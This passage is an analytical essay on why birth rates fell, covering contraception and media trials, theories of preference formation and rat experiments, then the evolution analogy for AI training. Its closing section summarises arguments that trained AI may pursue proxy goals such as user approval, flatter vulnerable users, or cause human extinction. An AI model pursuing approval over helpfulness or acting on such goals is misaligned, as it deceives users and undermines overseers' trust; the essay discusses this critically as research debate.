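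Births did not fall significantly. In the 2024 working paper by Dupas and colleagues, 62% of women in the discount group had a baby during the three years. The share was 1.7 percentage points lower in the free group, with a margin of error from 4.1 points lower to 0.7 points higher. If the largest fall in that range continued for 30 years, women would have about 0.4 fewer children each, in a country where they have nearly five on average.

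The vouchers did not increase contraceptive use either. About 53% of women in both groups used modern contraception at some point during the trial. Women with free vouchers were slightly more likely to redeem them (17% compared with 14%), but mostly for contraceptives they would have bought anyway. Counting only redeemed vouchers would have wrongly suggested that free supply attracted new users.

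The result is less surprising given how many children the women wanted. *The Effect of Free Contraception on Fertility in Burkina Faso*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs trials of anti-poverty policies, reports that 92% of the women wanted more children and 31% already used modern contraception when the trial began. On average, women wanted six children and men wanted nine. The researchers had not quite expected this. The Templeton Foundation, which helped fund the trial, describes it as a study of what might lead families to have more children than they privately want.

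At the start, 38% of the women had what family-planning organisations call an unmet need for contraception, meaning that they did not want a child in the next two years but were not using a modern method. Free vouchers raised use in this group by 1.8 percentage points, with a margin of error that extends up to about 5.5 points. Price alone was therefore probably stopping no more than about one in eighteen of them from using contraception. In the discount group, 44% of women with an unmet need used contraception at some point in the next three years anyway. Even among women who had said they could not afford contraception, the vouchers made no significant difference to births.

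Distance may have mattered more than price. Free vouchers raised contraceptive use by about six percentage points among women who lived within two kilometres of a health centre, but this result was no longer significant once Dupas and colleagues corrected for the many subgroups they tested.

These results count against the prediction that cheap contraception will lower births regardless of how many children people want. But they do not show what would happen where contraception first became available, because nine in ten of these women had already heard of it and nearly half had used it. The women were also fairly young, with 3.5 pregnancies on average, and few had as many children as they wanted, so the trial mostly tested whether they would space their births differently. In Brazil, the women who responded to television were at a later stage of childbearing and were deciding whether to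 stop having children.

### Debates, a film and mortality figures

Dupas and colleagues also tried to change people's beliefs. In 200 villages, they invited everyone to a public meeting where teams of villagers debated whether it is better to have many children or to invest more in a few, whether couples should follow the expectation to have a large family, and whether modern contraception is good. In another 100 villages, people watched a half-hour film in which actors had the same debates. The audience then voted, and organisers announced the results separately for men and women and for older and younger people. If villagers privately wanted smaller families but thought their neighbours disapproved, they could have learned from the results that they were wrong about their neighbours.

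On average, about a quarter of each village attended. Yet three years later, the meetings and the film had not changed people's own views, what they thought their community believed, their use of contraception or the number of births. Some families in other villages watched the film at home, with no more effect.

One possible reason is that people had few mistaken beliefs about others' opinions for the vote to correct. When the trial began, 87% of women already agreed that times were changing and that there was no social norm on family size. Many did think their community disapproved of contraception, at least before a first birth, but older people tended to hold more traditional views, so those who feared disapproval may have been right about what their elders thought. A vote cannot help much if the disapproval is real.

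The information about child deaths failed in a similar way. Parents who overestimate the danger might have extra children as insurance. On average, women thought about 20% of children died before age five, while the true figure in their areas was about 10.5%. Researchers showed some families a chart of the decline in child deaths in their province, and half of them said the information was new. But three years later, their average estimate was only about 0.3 percentage points lower than other people's. Nearly 30% of the women had lost a child, and this experience may have influenced their estimates more than the chart did.

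A single meeting, film or conversation was not enough to change what people in the trial believed, so the trial could not test whether a change in beliefs would have lowered births.

### Why parents wanted large families

Dupas and colleagues conclude that families in rural Burkina Faso have many children because they want them, largely for economic reasons. In their survey, 81% of women and 74% of men said they could not cope in old age without their children's support. Men expected only a fifth of their children to send home enough money to live on, so each additional child was another chance of getting that support. Children also work, and 39% of household heads said a lack of family labour was the main obstacle to expanding their farms.

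On this view, the way to lower births is to make large families less useful, through economic growth and better protection against poverty. Dupas and colleagues cite a study that tests part of this idea more directly. When the Namibian government extended old-age pensions in the 1990s, births fell, especially among women near the end of their childbearing years.

The economic explanation is plausible, but the trial did not test it. Dupas and colleagues inferred it from survey answers about why people have children, and by ruling out price and misinformation. The survey answers could also reflect a norm that one meeting was too weak to change. Where everyone expects children to support their parents, people have both financial and social reasons to have more children. To separate the two, researchers would need to change the financial value of children without changing what neighbours expect,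 as the Namibian pensions may have done.

### A radio campaign in the same country

A longer attempt at persuasion did change behaviour in Burkina Faso. Glennerster, Murray and Pouliquen (2026), in *Mass Media and Contraception Use*, randomly chose eight of 16 local radio stations to broadcast a family-planning campaign for two and a half years, from 2016 to 2018. These stations aired ten 90-second spots a day and three hour-long phone-in programmes a week, or about 195 hours a year. The other stations aired about 31 hours a year on family planning, much of it announcements about when and where free contraceptives were available.

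At the end, women in the campaign areas were 5.1 percentage points more likely to use modern contraception than women elsewhere, of whom 29.5% used it. Records from health centres also showed an increase, so women were not just telling interviewers what the campaign wanted to hear. To see how many people this represents, Glennerster and colleagues calculated a persuasion rate:

persuasion rate = rise in use / (share not already using × share who often listen to the radio)

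With the figures from the trial, this is 0.051 / (0.705 × 0.895), or about 8%, so the campaign persuaded roughly one in twelve of the listeners who would not otherwise have used contraception.

It did so by changing what women knew, not how many children they wanted. The share who believed that modern contraception causes sterility fell from 26% to 17%, but their ideal number of children stayed the same. Most of the response came from women who were using contraception at the start, many of whom would otherwise have stopped, and from those with an unmet need for it. This fits the Kenyan evidence that women responded more to information than to pressure.

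Births also seem to have fallen, though the evidence for this is weaker. In the campaign areas, 15.9% of women had given birth in the past year, compared with 17.4% elsewhere, a reduction of about 9%. If the campaign had no effect, a difference at least this large would still appear by chance about 7% of the time, and Glennerster and colleagues had not listed births as an outcome in advance. The two Burkina Faso trials' findings on births are therefore closer than their headline results suggest, since the voucher trial could not rule out a fall of 6.5%. The trials differ more clearly on contraceptive use, which the campaign raised and the free vouchers did not. Murray works for the organisation that ran the campaign, though she did not handle the data.

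The same trial also tested what radio does without a campaign. Glennerster and colleagues gave solar-powered radios to randomly chosen women who had none at home. In the campaign areas, the radios raised contraceptive use by 5.3 percentage points. In the other areas, they lowered it by 4.6 points, and by 8.7 points among women with an unmet need for contraception. The radios did not change how many children the women wanted or make them more likely to believe that contraception causes sterility.

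Glennerster and colleagues suspect that the radios reminded women what their neighbours thought. Debates and phone-in programmes took up 17% of the most popular listening hours, and callers often condemned family planning. Most women in the area did not use contraception, so a woman who wanted to fit in would have had a reason to stop. If this is right, it is some of the best evidence that conformity can keep births high, an effect that was hard to detect in the village studies of friends. But this is a conjecture, because the researchers did not directly measure the pressure women felt. Husbands could also listen to the radios, and may have been the ones who changed their minds.

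Glennerster and colleagues suggest that media push people towards the typical behaviour of the audience they join. This could also explain why television lowered births in other countries. Cable television and novelas connected poor rural viewers to a national audience with smaller families, while local radio connected Burkinabè women to an audience much like themselves. The explanation fits India fairly well but Brazil less well, where parents named their children after characters and the typical heroine had no children. In Brazil, the content of the programmes probably mattered as well as the audience.

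### Health workers at the door

Several programmes have combined persuasion with contraceptives that were free or easier to get. The best known is the Matlab programme in Bangladesh, which began in 1977. Its health workers delivered contraceptives and also explained the methods, answered questions and dealt with side effects. An earlier project there, which mainly handed out pills and condoms, had raised contraceptive use only briefly. The table compares Matlab with three other programmes that Dupas and colleagues discuss.

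| Programme | What it offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Matlab, Bangladesh | Free contraceptives at home, with education and counselling | Lifetime fertility 14% to 23% lower |
| Navrongo, Ghana | Better access, with education and counselling | Fertility 15% lower |
| Malawi | Better access and counselling for women who had recently given birth | Birth rate of 5% instead of 9% over two years |
| Ethiopia | Contraceptives on credit only | No significant effect on fertility |

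The pattern suggests that supplying contraceptives works better when someone also gives advice, but four programmes in different countries are not enough to prove it. Critics have found flaws in the design of the Matlab and Navrongo experiments. In Matlab, for example, the programme covered blocks of neighbouring villages instead of villages chosen at random. The Malawian women may only have postponed their next birth. Home visits also remove the need to travel, so counselling may not explain the whole effect.

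Women in Bangladesh also had more use for contraception than women in Burkina Faso. Surveys in the mid-1970s found that Bangladeshi women wanted about four children on average, while the total fertility rate was above six. Many couples therefore already had as many children as they wanted and could have more by accident.

An experiment in Taichung, Taiwan, shows how information can spread beyond the people a programme contacts. *Family Planning in Taiwan* (1969), by Ronald Freedman and John Takeshita, describes how health workers divided the city into about 2,400 small neighbourhoods in 1963. They relied on posters in some, sent letters to couples in others, and in others visited homes to talk to wives, or to wives and husbands. Letters had little effect, and including husbands in the visits added little. Many of the women who took up contraception lived in neighbourhoods the health workers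 had not visited, and some came from outside the city.

The most popular method in Taichung was the intrauterine device, which was new there, so women had a good reason to ask each other about it. Posters covered the whole city, so some women would have adopted it without hearing about it from a neighbour. Taiwan's birth rate was already falling, and many of the couples had as many children as they wanted. The experiment is therefore better evidence that news of a method spreads by word of mouth than that a preference for small families spreads that way.

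Couples do not always agree on how many children they want. In Zambia, Nava Ashraf, Erica Field and Jean Lee gave some women access to contraceptives in private and others with their husbands present. The women in the second group were less likely to use methods they could conceal, and 27% more likely to have a baby. Supplying contraceptives can therefore affect births if it lets someone act on a wish that their partner opposes.

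### When supply and persuasion work

The experiments suggest that cheaper contraception lowers births only when enough people want to avoid a pregnancy and cannot already do so. In rural Burkina Faso, most women wanted more children, and many of those who wanted to wait could already get contraceptives. In Matlab and Taichung, more couples wanted to stop having children. The same free implant could therefore reduce births substantially in one place and hardly at all in another, even if sexual desire were equally strong in both.

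Persuasion seems to need time, but the long programmes also differed from the short ones in what they told people, so length may not be the main reason for their success. Globo's viewers watched novelas for years, Matlab's health workers returned every two weeks, and the Burkina Faso radio campaign ran several times a day for two and a half years. The village meetings and the film took an afternoon at most. In areas without a campaign, the radios gave women a year and a half of extra exposure and moved them in the opposite direction. None of these studies randomly compared the same message over a week and over several years, which would separate length from content.

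The experiments also differ in the kind of change they produced. The radio campaign helped women act on wishes they already had, and much of the work in Matlab and Taichung probably did the same. Brazil's novelas are the best candidate for changing how many children women wanted. But the census data that La Ferrara and colleagues used recorded only births, so the change in wishes is an inference from behaviour.

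## Does a new option reveal a goal or help to create it?

When women start using contraceptives after a clinic opens, they may have wanted fewer children all along, or they may have begun to want fewer after talking to nurses and neighbours. Birth records would look the same either way. A farmer's wife who stops at three children the year after the clinic opens could fit either explanation, or something in between.

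She may have had a latent preference. In that case she had wanted to stop for years and lacked only a method.

She may instead have had a stable goal that a small family now serves better. Perhaps she always wanted her family to be respected, which used to require several sons to work the land but now requires only one child with a diploma.

Or stopping at three may be a constructed goal, a new one that she formed through learning or deliberation. She had never thought about how many children to have until she met women who planned their families, and she came to want three for its own sake.

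Finally, a change in norms may have led her to give more weight to a goal she already had. She always liked both babies and time to herself, but her neighbours used to call women selfish for having only three children. Once the neighbours stopped saying this, she let her own time count for more.

| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Latent preference | Women start using a method as soon as it arrives, even if they know no other users, and the number of children they want stays the same |
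| Stable goal, new means | Births rise again if large families once more bring respect, even while contraceptives stay cheap |
| Constructed goal | The same women want fewer children after meeting the idea than before, and go on wanting fewer when the original inducement has gone |
| Old goal, new weight | Choices follow other people's approval, and shift back when women move somewhere with different norms |

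To apply these tests, researchers would have to ask people what they want before the option arrives and follow them afterwards. They have seldom done this. Even then, it could be hard to tell a constructed goal from an old goal that has become more important, because people who live under a norm for long enough may keep to it after they move away.

A latent preference need not be innate, either. The farmer's wife may have decided to stop at three children after a hard birth or a talk with her sister, years before the clinic opened. The clinic would then reveal a goal she had already acquired.

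### Ready, willing and able

Ansley Coale, who led the Princeton project, proposed in 1973 that births within marriage fall substantially only under three conditions. Family size must be "within the calculus of conscious choice", having fewer children must be an advantage, and effective techniques for reducing births must be available. The blog post *Three general prerequisites for a major fall in marital fertility* (2019) transcribes these conditions.

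Lesthaeghe and Vanderhoeft (2001), in *Ready, Willing, and Able*, turned these conditions into a model. People are ready if having fewer children would benefit them. They are willing if they find birth control morally acceptable and believe that people can and may interfere with nature. They are able if they have the means. Each person has a score from 0 to 1 on each condition, and the lowest score determines how far that person controls births:

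S = min(R, W, A)

A woman who scores 0.8 for readiness, 0.9 for willingness and 0.2 for ability has an overall score of 0.2. Better supplies could raise it to 0.8. If her willingness were 0.2 instead, better supplies would leave her overall score at 0.2.

Lesthaeghe and Vanderhoeft illustrate this with an imaginary population in which 50% of women are ready, about 31% are willing and 91% are able. If the conditions are independent, 14% of women meet all three and use contraception. Making every woman able would raise use only to about 16%, whereas making every woman willing would raise it to about 45%.

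The imaginary population closely matches a 1992 survey of married women in Niger, but a population in which 91% were willing and 31% were able would also closely match it. The survey separates women only into users, women who want a baby soon, and women who want to wait or stop but use nothing. Researchers have to ask the women in the last group to find out what holds them back.

In Mali in 1995–96, 44% of these women gave reasons to do with knowledge, access or cost, and 40% gave reasons such as religion, a husband's opposition or fear for their health. In Zimbabwe the figures were 36% and 47% in 1988, and 9% and 85% in 1994. Lesthaeghe and Vanderhoeft suggest that a lack of willingness tends to become the main obstacle as a fertility transition proceeds.

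Some of this shift would happen even if nobody's attitudes changed. Women who lack only access to contraception start using it when it becomes available and so leave the group, while women who object to it stay. By 1994 the group was also small in Zimbabwe, at 13% of the women in the analysis, compared with 59% who used contraception.

More than half of the Zimbabwean women's objections were fears about health, which Lesthaeghe and Vanderhoeft count as unwillingness. But a woman who avoids the pill because she thinks it will make her ill is not necessarily following a norm. If her fear is mistaken, correcting it could let her act on a preference she already has. The radio campaign in Burkina Faso seems to have had this effect.

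Coale's conditions therefore help identify what prevents smaller families, but they do not explain how people came to meet those conditions. A woman may become ready because school fees have risen or because she has come to enjoy her job. Either change would raise the same score, but only the second involves something new that she values.

### Whether people had a number in mind

It is hard to say that people have a latent preference for a small family if they have never thought of family size as something to choose. The demographer Etienne van de Walle (1992), in *Fertility transition, conscious choice, and numeracy*, argued that people can't consciously choose a family size unless they think of it as a number, and that many did not before the fertility transition. When interviewers asked women in high-fertility countries how many children they wanted, many answered "don't know" or "it's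 up to God". On van de Walle's view, these women had no target family size for contraception to reveal.

Later surveys fit part of this argument. Frye and Bachan, in *The demography of words*, used 19 years of data from 32 countries and found that answers without a number became rarer mainly in the early stages of a country's fertility transition. This does not show that thinking in numbers makes births fall, because schooling could make women more used to numerical questions and separately give them reasons to have fewer children.

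Births can also fall before people have a target number of children. Hayford and Agadjanian note that fertility had begun to decline in some parts of sub-Saharan Africa while many people still gave no number when asked how many children they wanted. Longer gaps between births can produce such a decline. A woman who gives birth every two and a half years from age 20 to 40 has nine children. If she waits four years each time, perhaps to recover her strength, she has six, even if she never decides how many children to have.

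A woman might also not give a number because she does not know how many births she needs. She may want four children to survive but be unable to tell whether one in ten or one in three will die. Hayford and Agadjanian (2011), in *Uncertain future, non-numeric preferences, and the fertility transition*, tested this idea with a 2006 survey of 1,680 married women in southern Mozambique. In the province where they lived, about a quarter of adults had HIV, and many husbands worked in South Africa without sending home a steady income.

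Women were more likely to give no number where child deaths or deaths from HIV were more common, and where their households were less economically secure. The link with unstable marriages was weaker. This supports the view that "up to God" is often a sensible answer from someone who cannot predict what will happen. The evidence is not conclusive, because poorer women may also have less experience with this kind of question, and studies in Nigeria and Costa Rica found that educated women were more likely to give a number.

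Women who give no number when asked how many children they want may well have preferences. Hayford and Agadjanian describe a study of Guatemala and northern India that tried to work out what such women wanted. The women did not seem to want especially large families, and the family sizes they wanted apparently varied over the same range as other women's.

Non-numeric answers have also been a minority in most recent surveys. *Uncertain future* reports that in nine of 26 sub-Saharan countries, at least 10% of women gave such an answer. *Unrealized fertility among women in low and middle-income countries* reports that the share among women aged 44 to 48 was 29% in Chad and 25% in Afghanistan, but below 1% in India, Nepal and South Africa. Women of that age have nearly finished having children, though, so their answers are weak evidence of whether they had a number in mind when they began.

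Van de Walle's evidence is good reason to doubt that most people always had a small family in mind and lacked only the means to achieve it. It is much weaker evidence that they had no wishes about childbearing. A woman who cannot say whether she wants four children or seven may still be sure that she does not want to be pregnant this year.

### Demand that existed already

Many women say that they want to avoid pregnancy but use no contraception. In Burkina Faso in 1993, this was true of 49% of the married women in Lesthaeghe and Vanderhoeft's analysis, which left out women who were pregnant or could not conceive. In Ghana it was 41%. These figures are based on what women say and may overstate latent demand. The later voucher trial in Burkina Faso suggests that price was keeping very few such women from using contraception.

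The economist Lant Pritchett argued in 1994 that birth rates differ between countries mainly because people want different numbers of children, and that differences in the supply of contraceptives matter little. Hayford and Agadjanian cite his finding that desired family size accounted for more than 90% of the variation in fertility between the developing countries he studied. If that is right, most people in high-fertility countries already had preferences about family size and were having about as many children as they wanted. This counts against the view that new contraceptives created the wish for fewer children, but it also makes a large latent preference for fewer children unlikely.

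Parents may be reluctant to say that they wanted fewer children than they have, which would inflate the 90% figure by making reported wishes match births too closely. A local norm could also shape both wishes and births.

Some measures of what people want also depend on when they have children. N-IUSSP's *Fertility transitions in the global south: do preferences matter?* discusses this problem for one such measure, the share of women who want no more children. Suppose every woman in two countries wants exactly four children. In one country, women have them at 20, 22, 24 and 26, and in the other at 24, 28, 32 and 36. If women's ages are spread evenly between 20 and 40, 70% of women in the first country want no more, compared with 20% in the second.

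People's ability to act on their wishes also varies. C-Fam's *Forming a family is not like playing blackjack*, a critical commentary from an advocacy group, quotes a finding by Günther and Harttgen that women in sub-Saharan Africa were less able than women in other developing countries to have the number of children they wanted. Pritchett could be right about most of the difference between countries even if many women lacked the means to stop having children.

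Romania provides more direct evidence of existing demand because the government took away a method of limiting births and later restored it. The abortion ban roughly doubled the total fertility rate within a year, from about 1.9 to 3.7, though the rise was temporary. When a new government legalised abortion at the end of 1989, births dropped quickly. The speed of both changes suggests that many people wanted small families throughout and that the law affected only their ability to have them, since their goals would probably not have changed on the same schedule as the law. But the economic crisis after 1989 also gave people a reason to postpone children.

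But Romanians already had small families before the ban, so this evidence cannot show that the preference existed before the country's fertility transition. People could have acquired it from their parents, neighbours or employers decades earlier. Pritchett's figures have the same limitation, since they show that the number of children people want correlates with the number they have, but not where those wishes came from.

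### Preferences that people work out as they go

Psychologists have found that people who readily state a preference may not have had it before someone asked. For example, many people choose an 8 in 9 chance of winning $4 over a 1 in 9 chance of winning $40, but ask for more money to give up the chance of $40 than to give up the chance of $4. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who studied such reversals, argued that people often construct a preference from whatever the question brings to mind.

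Ní Bhrolcháin and Beaujouan (2015) apply this idea to family size in *How real are reproductive goals?*. Most people start a family only once, so they have little practice at the decision, and they have to weigh children against many other things. According to the paper, young adults often have only vague preferences, which become clearer as they meet partners, see how others live and have children of their own. Ní Bhrolcháin and Beaujouan suggest that people may discover their preferred family size rather than have it as a goal that guides them from the start.

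About two-fifths of British women under 35 were unsure whether they would have a child, or another child, and this changed little between 1991 and 2007. The share counted as uncertain also depended heavily on the answers offered. In 1990 women could answer "yes", "no" or "don't know", and 9% counted as uncertain. In 1991 the survey added "probably yes" and "probably not", and the share rose to 29%, though it is very unlikely that women's actual uncertainty tripled in a year.

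Plans to have children often failed too. In most of the follow-up studies that Ní Bhrolcháin and Beaujouan reviewed, 40% to 70% of people who intended to have a child had not had one when researchers returned 2 to 18 years later. In an American survey, 31% of women who became pregnant after their contraception failed still described the pregnancy as intended.

These findings make it hard to believe that most people have a fixed number of children in mind. But the British survey asked women whether they *thought* they would have children, not whether they wanted them. Ní Bhrolcháin and Beaujouan point out that a woman may not know whether she will find a partner, whether he will want children or whether she will be able to conceive. A woman who badly wants two children could therefore answer "probably yes" because she is unsure about her future rather than her preferences.

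The reversals with bets have a similar limit. The participants were inconsistent about how to trade a likely prize against a large one, but presumably they all wanted money. Similarly, a woman could construct her views on a third child from wishes she has had for years, such as to be with her children and to sleep.

Recent surveys may show old wishes gaining weight in this way. *Falling Fertility* (2026) analyses cross-national surveys in which the average ideal number of children fell from 2.42 to 2.31 between 2012 and 2022, while the share of people intending to have a child within three years fell from 28% to 21% over a similar period. The changes in attitude that best accounted for the declines included a growing belief that children interfere with parents' freedom and more acceptance of paid work for mothers of young children. People surely valued freedom before 2012, so they seem to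 be giving it more weight rather than adopting a new goal. However, the analysis relates these attitudes to people's wishes about having children and doesn't show which came first. Someone who has decided against children for other reasons may then be more inclined to mention freedom.

### Thirsty rats and salty levers

"Discovering" a preference could mean finding out about a response one already had. A man may learn how much he enjoys babies only after his first child is born, although he would have enjoyed them just as much five years earlier. Experiments with rats show this kind of learning more clearly, because researchers can control everything a rat has tasted.

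The LessWrong post *Incentive learning vs Dead Sea salt experiment* describes an experiment by the psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The researchers later tested the rats when they were thirsty but not hungry, with the lever and chain disconnected so that the rats couldn't learn anything new from the results. The rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. But rats that had drunk sugar water while thirsty before training strongly preferred the lever.

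Psychologists call this incentive learning. The rats presumably did not need to learn to enjoy a drink when thirsty, but they had to experience one before it affected which action they chose. A value can therefore have an innate basis and still require experience before it guides a plan.

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013), Robinson and Berridge found that some values need no such experience. They repeatedly showed 12 rats a metal lever that came out of the wall with a sound, then squirted water about three times as salty as seawater into the rats' mouths. The rats hated the salt water. They turned away when the lever appeared, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. A second lever came before sugar water, and a third was followed by nothing.

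After at least 50 pairings of lever and salt, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that produce a strong need for salt. The rats had never been short of salt before. The next day the lever appeared again, but without the salt water. The rats went to it the first time they saw it, and sniffed, grabbed and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as often as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change. Once their salt levels returned to normal, the rats lost much of their interest in the salt lever.

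This result is strong evidence for an innate value that depends on the state of the body. The rats had only ever found the salt disgusting, and they had learned that the lever meant salt, so their experience gave them reason to avoid the lever. They could not have learned that salt is pleasant during a shortage, because they had never been short of salt before and the researchers tested them before they could taste the salt again. The rule that made salt attractive when they needed it must have come from somewhere other than their experience of salt, and the obvious candidate is their genes.

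Robinson and Berridge describe the change with a model that, in simplified form, is

current value of the cue = learned value + log κ

where κ reflects the current state of the brain and equals 1 in the state in which the animal learned about the cue. If the learned value is −2, the rat avoids the lever. If the salt shortage raises log κ from 0 to 5, the current value becomes +3 and the rat approaches it, although the learned value has not changed. The equation describes the reversal more than it explains it. A general increase in κ would make all three levers more attractive, so something must also link this particular bodily need to this particular taste.

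The special nature of salt does not fully explain the difference between the experiments, since Robinson and Berridge cite earlier work in which salt-deprived rats did not work for salt until they had tasted it in that state. They think the distinctive cue in their own experiment mattered because it could itself become attractive. The LessWrong post suggests that the delay mattered too. The salt arrived as soon as the lever went back into the wall, whereas Dickinson and Balleine's rats had to press a lever, walk to a drinking place and open a flap. In one of Balleine's studies, rats that had learned to press a food lever while hungry kept pressing it when they were full, but seldom opened the flap to get the food. Their lack of appetite seems to have affected their behaviour only when the food was close.

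Dickinson noticed something similar on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick. The next morning he was thirsty and went looking for more watermelon, and he felt nauseous only when he came near the stalls.

The salt experiment shows that an animal's behaviour can reverse at once without any new goal, so a sudden fall in births is not enough to show that people have acquired one. Sexual desire may work somewhat like the appetite for salt, as an innate response to something close at hand. But the consequences of a third child are spread over decades, and nobody has found an innate response to having two children instead of six. If rats need experience to value a drink that is a few steps away, people probably need experience, advice or reasoning to value a small family. This is only an analogy, since people can imagine distant outcomes far better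 than rats can.

### When the rules for learning misfire

The evidence so far suggests that many people acquired their reasons for having few children during their lives. A supporter of an innate explanation can accept this and still argue that the mismatch lies in how people learn. In *A Theory of Culture for Evolutionary Demography*, Colleran (2024) explains that what people inherit through culture can come to conflict with what benefits their genes, even though the biases that guide their learning evolved to be useful.

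Prestige bias is one way this could happen. Suppose that in a farming village the most respected families raise six children and the others raise four. A girl who copies respected people will tend to have more children than average. Her granddaughter follows the same rule in a town where the most respected people have two children and the others have three, so she will tend to have fewer than average. The inherited rule is the same, but different people are respected, and they have fewer children.

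Schools and mass media could make the rule misfire more often. In a small community, a child can watch respected adults for years and see whether their children survive and prosper. A pupil sees a teacher mainly at work, and a television viewer may admire a fictional character. Both learn a lot about the person's clothes, speech and career, but little about how many descendants people who live that way tend to have.

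On this argument, small families still count as mismatch behaviour because the learning rule is inherited. The argument also explains why people would adopt a habit that reduces their number of descendants, which is puzzling if culture is the only explanation given. If everyone inherits similar learning rules, it helps to explain why populations with different religions and economies have ended up with small families.

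But accepting this argument means giving up the main claim of the drive account, that people went on wanting the same things while contraception changed the results. A rule for whom to copy does not specify what to want, so predicting family size requires knowing whom people admire and why. That depends on a society's history rather than its members' genes. The argument also does not predict that births will fall when contraceptives arrive, since people might copy small families long before then or still refuse to copy them long afterwards.

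The argument may also explain too much. People learn everything with capacities that have some innate basis, so one could describe chess, celibacy and stamp collecting as misfires of innate learning rules. To be informative, the explanation has to specify a rule and predict where it will lower births. Results for prestige bias are mixed. Viewers of Brazilian soap operas responded most when a heroine rose in society, as the rule predicts, but popular and wealthy women had no special influence in the Ethiopian villages. Perhaps few of those women had anything to gain from a small family, but that would mean the villagers considered the practical consequences of family size and not just prestige.

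The rules may not be entirely innate either. Colleran notes in her earlier review that people should weigh learning from others against working things out for themselves, and so use different strategies in different conditions. A child who gets good marks by listening to teachers may come to trust teachers more than grandparents, and so learn whom to copy as well as what to do.

Finally, a rule can reduce the number of descendants a person leaves and still help that person get what they want. If a girl copies her teacher because she wants a salary and a house of her own, and she gets both, she has learned correctly how to reach her goal. Having one child instead of five is a failure only if the goal was to leave descendants, and few people seem to have had that goal.

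## What the contraception example can show about AI training

Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, yet few people want descendants above all else. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treat this gap as a warning about AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI trained to be helpful will probably end up wanting something else, and that a superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity as a side effect of pursuing that goal.

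*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, begins with squirrels, which hide nuts without knowing that this spreads their genes, and perhaps without knowing that they will be hungry in winter. A squirrel that hid nuts as part of a plan to have offspring would need a brain that understood winter, food and mating, and its ancestors had to survive many winters before any such brain existed. Mutation could produce an urge to hide nuts much more easily, just as people could more easily evolve a liking for sugar than a concept of nutrition. Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Thou Art Godshatter* makes the related point that no brain represented the idea of natural selection until less than two centuries ago, so nobody could have had genetic fitness as a goal before then.

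Yudkowsky and Soares call human desires "brittle proxies of proxies". Sweetness was a proxy for nutrition, which was a proxy for reproduction. These links held while people had few options and weakened as technology gave them more. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares says the small difference between what people pursued and what was good for them became large once they could make Oreos and Doritos. The fourth chapter of their book uses condoms to make the same point, according to *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy*.

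Gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the score. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to produce whatever motives are easiest to reach, as natural selection does. For example, if people rate a model's answers, a motive to help the user and a motive to win the user's approval could both lead to high ratings.

Suppose that being helpful and winning approval call for the same answer in 98% of training cases. A system that cares only about approval will give the helpful answer 98% of the time. In the other 2%, its flattering answers may get better ratings than helpful ones would. If people later use it for questions where the two aims conflict half the time, it will be helpful only half the time, although its motives haven't changed. Yudkowsky and Soares see an early sign of this in chatbots that kept flattering users who were at risk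 of psychosis.

### What the book's supplement says about culture

This argument matches the drive account of small families, which fits the birth records poorly. Much of the change seems to have been in what people learned to want or to think acceptable.

The supplement *Human Values Are Contingent* accepts that people get many of their values from arguments and experiences in their own society, though it does not discuss birth rates. Its main example is slavery, which Yudkowsky and Soares think ended partly because Christians believed that all people were equal before God. They suggest that if that belief had not spread, the idea of equal moral worth might not have spread either.

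They conclude from this that developers can't just raise an AI like a child and expect it to become a good citizen, because culture's effect on people depended on the details of human brains. Sympathy may have begun when our ancestors used their own brains as a model for predicting other people's. An AI does not start out with a brain like ours, so it cannot predict people that way. A different species would also have responded differently to each event in human history, and the differences would have compounded.

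This is a good reason not to assume that giving an AI a human upbringing would have human results, but a weaker reason to expect bad results. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI to a robot arm, which works without blood or skin. But if a robot arm can do the work of a human arm by other means, an AI might also come to care about people by other means. They would presumably answer that most ways of doing well in training do not involve caring about anyone. That may be true, but it does not follow from the facts about culture.

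Their point about variety fits the fertility evidence better. They note that people's values differ widely, which would worry an engineer who wanted every product to behave alike. Amish families and their neighbours have similar genes but very different numbers of children. If a training method produced systems whose behaviour varied this much with experience, testing a few copies would reveal little about the rest.

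### Two ways to compare people with AI systems

Whether AI developers should worry that people learn to have small families depends on which part of an AI's history resembles a human lifetime. Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* compares gradient descent to human evolution and in-context learning to human learning. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher who criticises the evolution analogy, compares training to a person's lifetime. In Pope's comparison, the genome corresponds to choices developers make before training, such as the network's structure and its reward, the score that training is meant to raise.

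| In humans | If evolution is training | If a lifetime is training |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Developers' search for a good design |
| Genome | Weights | Network structure, learning method and reward |
| A lifetime | Learning in context or in use | Gradient descent |
| Culture | What the system reads, remembers and picks up from others after release | Training data |
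| Arrival of contraception | A new option after release | A new option during training |
| Coming to want a small family | A goal acquired after release | A goal acquired during training |

If evolution is training, contraception is like a tool that an AI system first receives after release. But a woman born in 1970 grew up with the pill, so if her lifetime is training, contraception was part of it. In Pope's terms, she and her distant ancestors are separate training runs in different environments, rather than one system that behaved well in training and badly after release.

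Neither comparison fits very well. A newborn can't speak, but a language model's weights already hold much of what people have written. They contain culture as well as something like instincts, which counts against treating them as a genome. But people keep learning until they die, whereas gradient descent usually stops before a model is released. A woman who decides at 35 that she wants no more children has no counterpart in a model that has finished training, unless the model can also learn in use.

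Birth records can show that people acquired the wish for small families during their lives, but not whether a human life is more like training a model or using one. People who agree on every fact about French villages could therefore still disagree about whether AI developers should worry.

### How quickly culture accumulates

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) addresses the fear that an AI system's abilities will suddenly extend to many new areas but its good behaviour will not. Soares calls this the "sharp left turn". Human history looks like a precedent, because people gained science, industry and birth control in a very short time by evolutionary standards.

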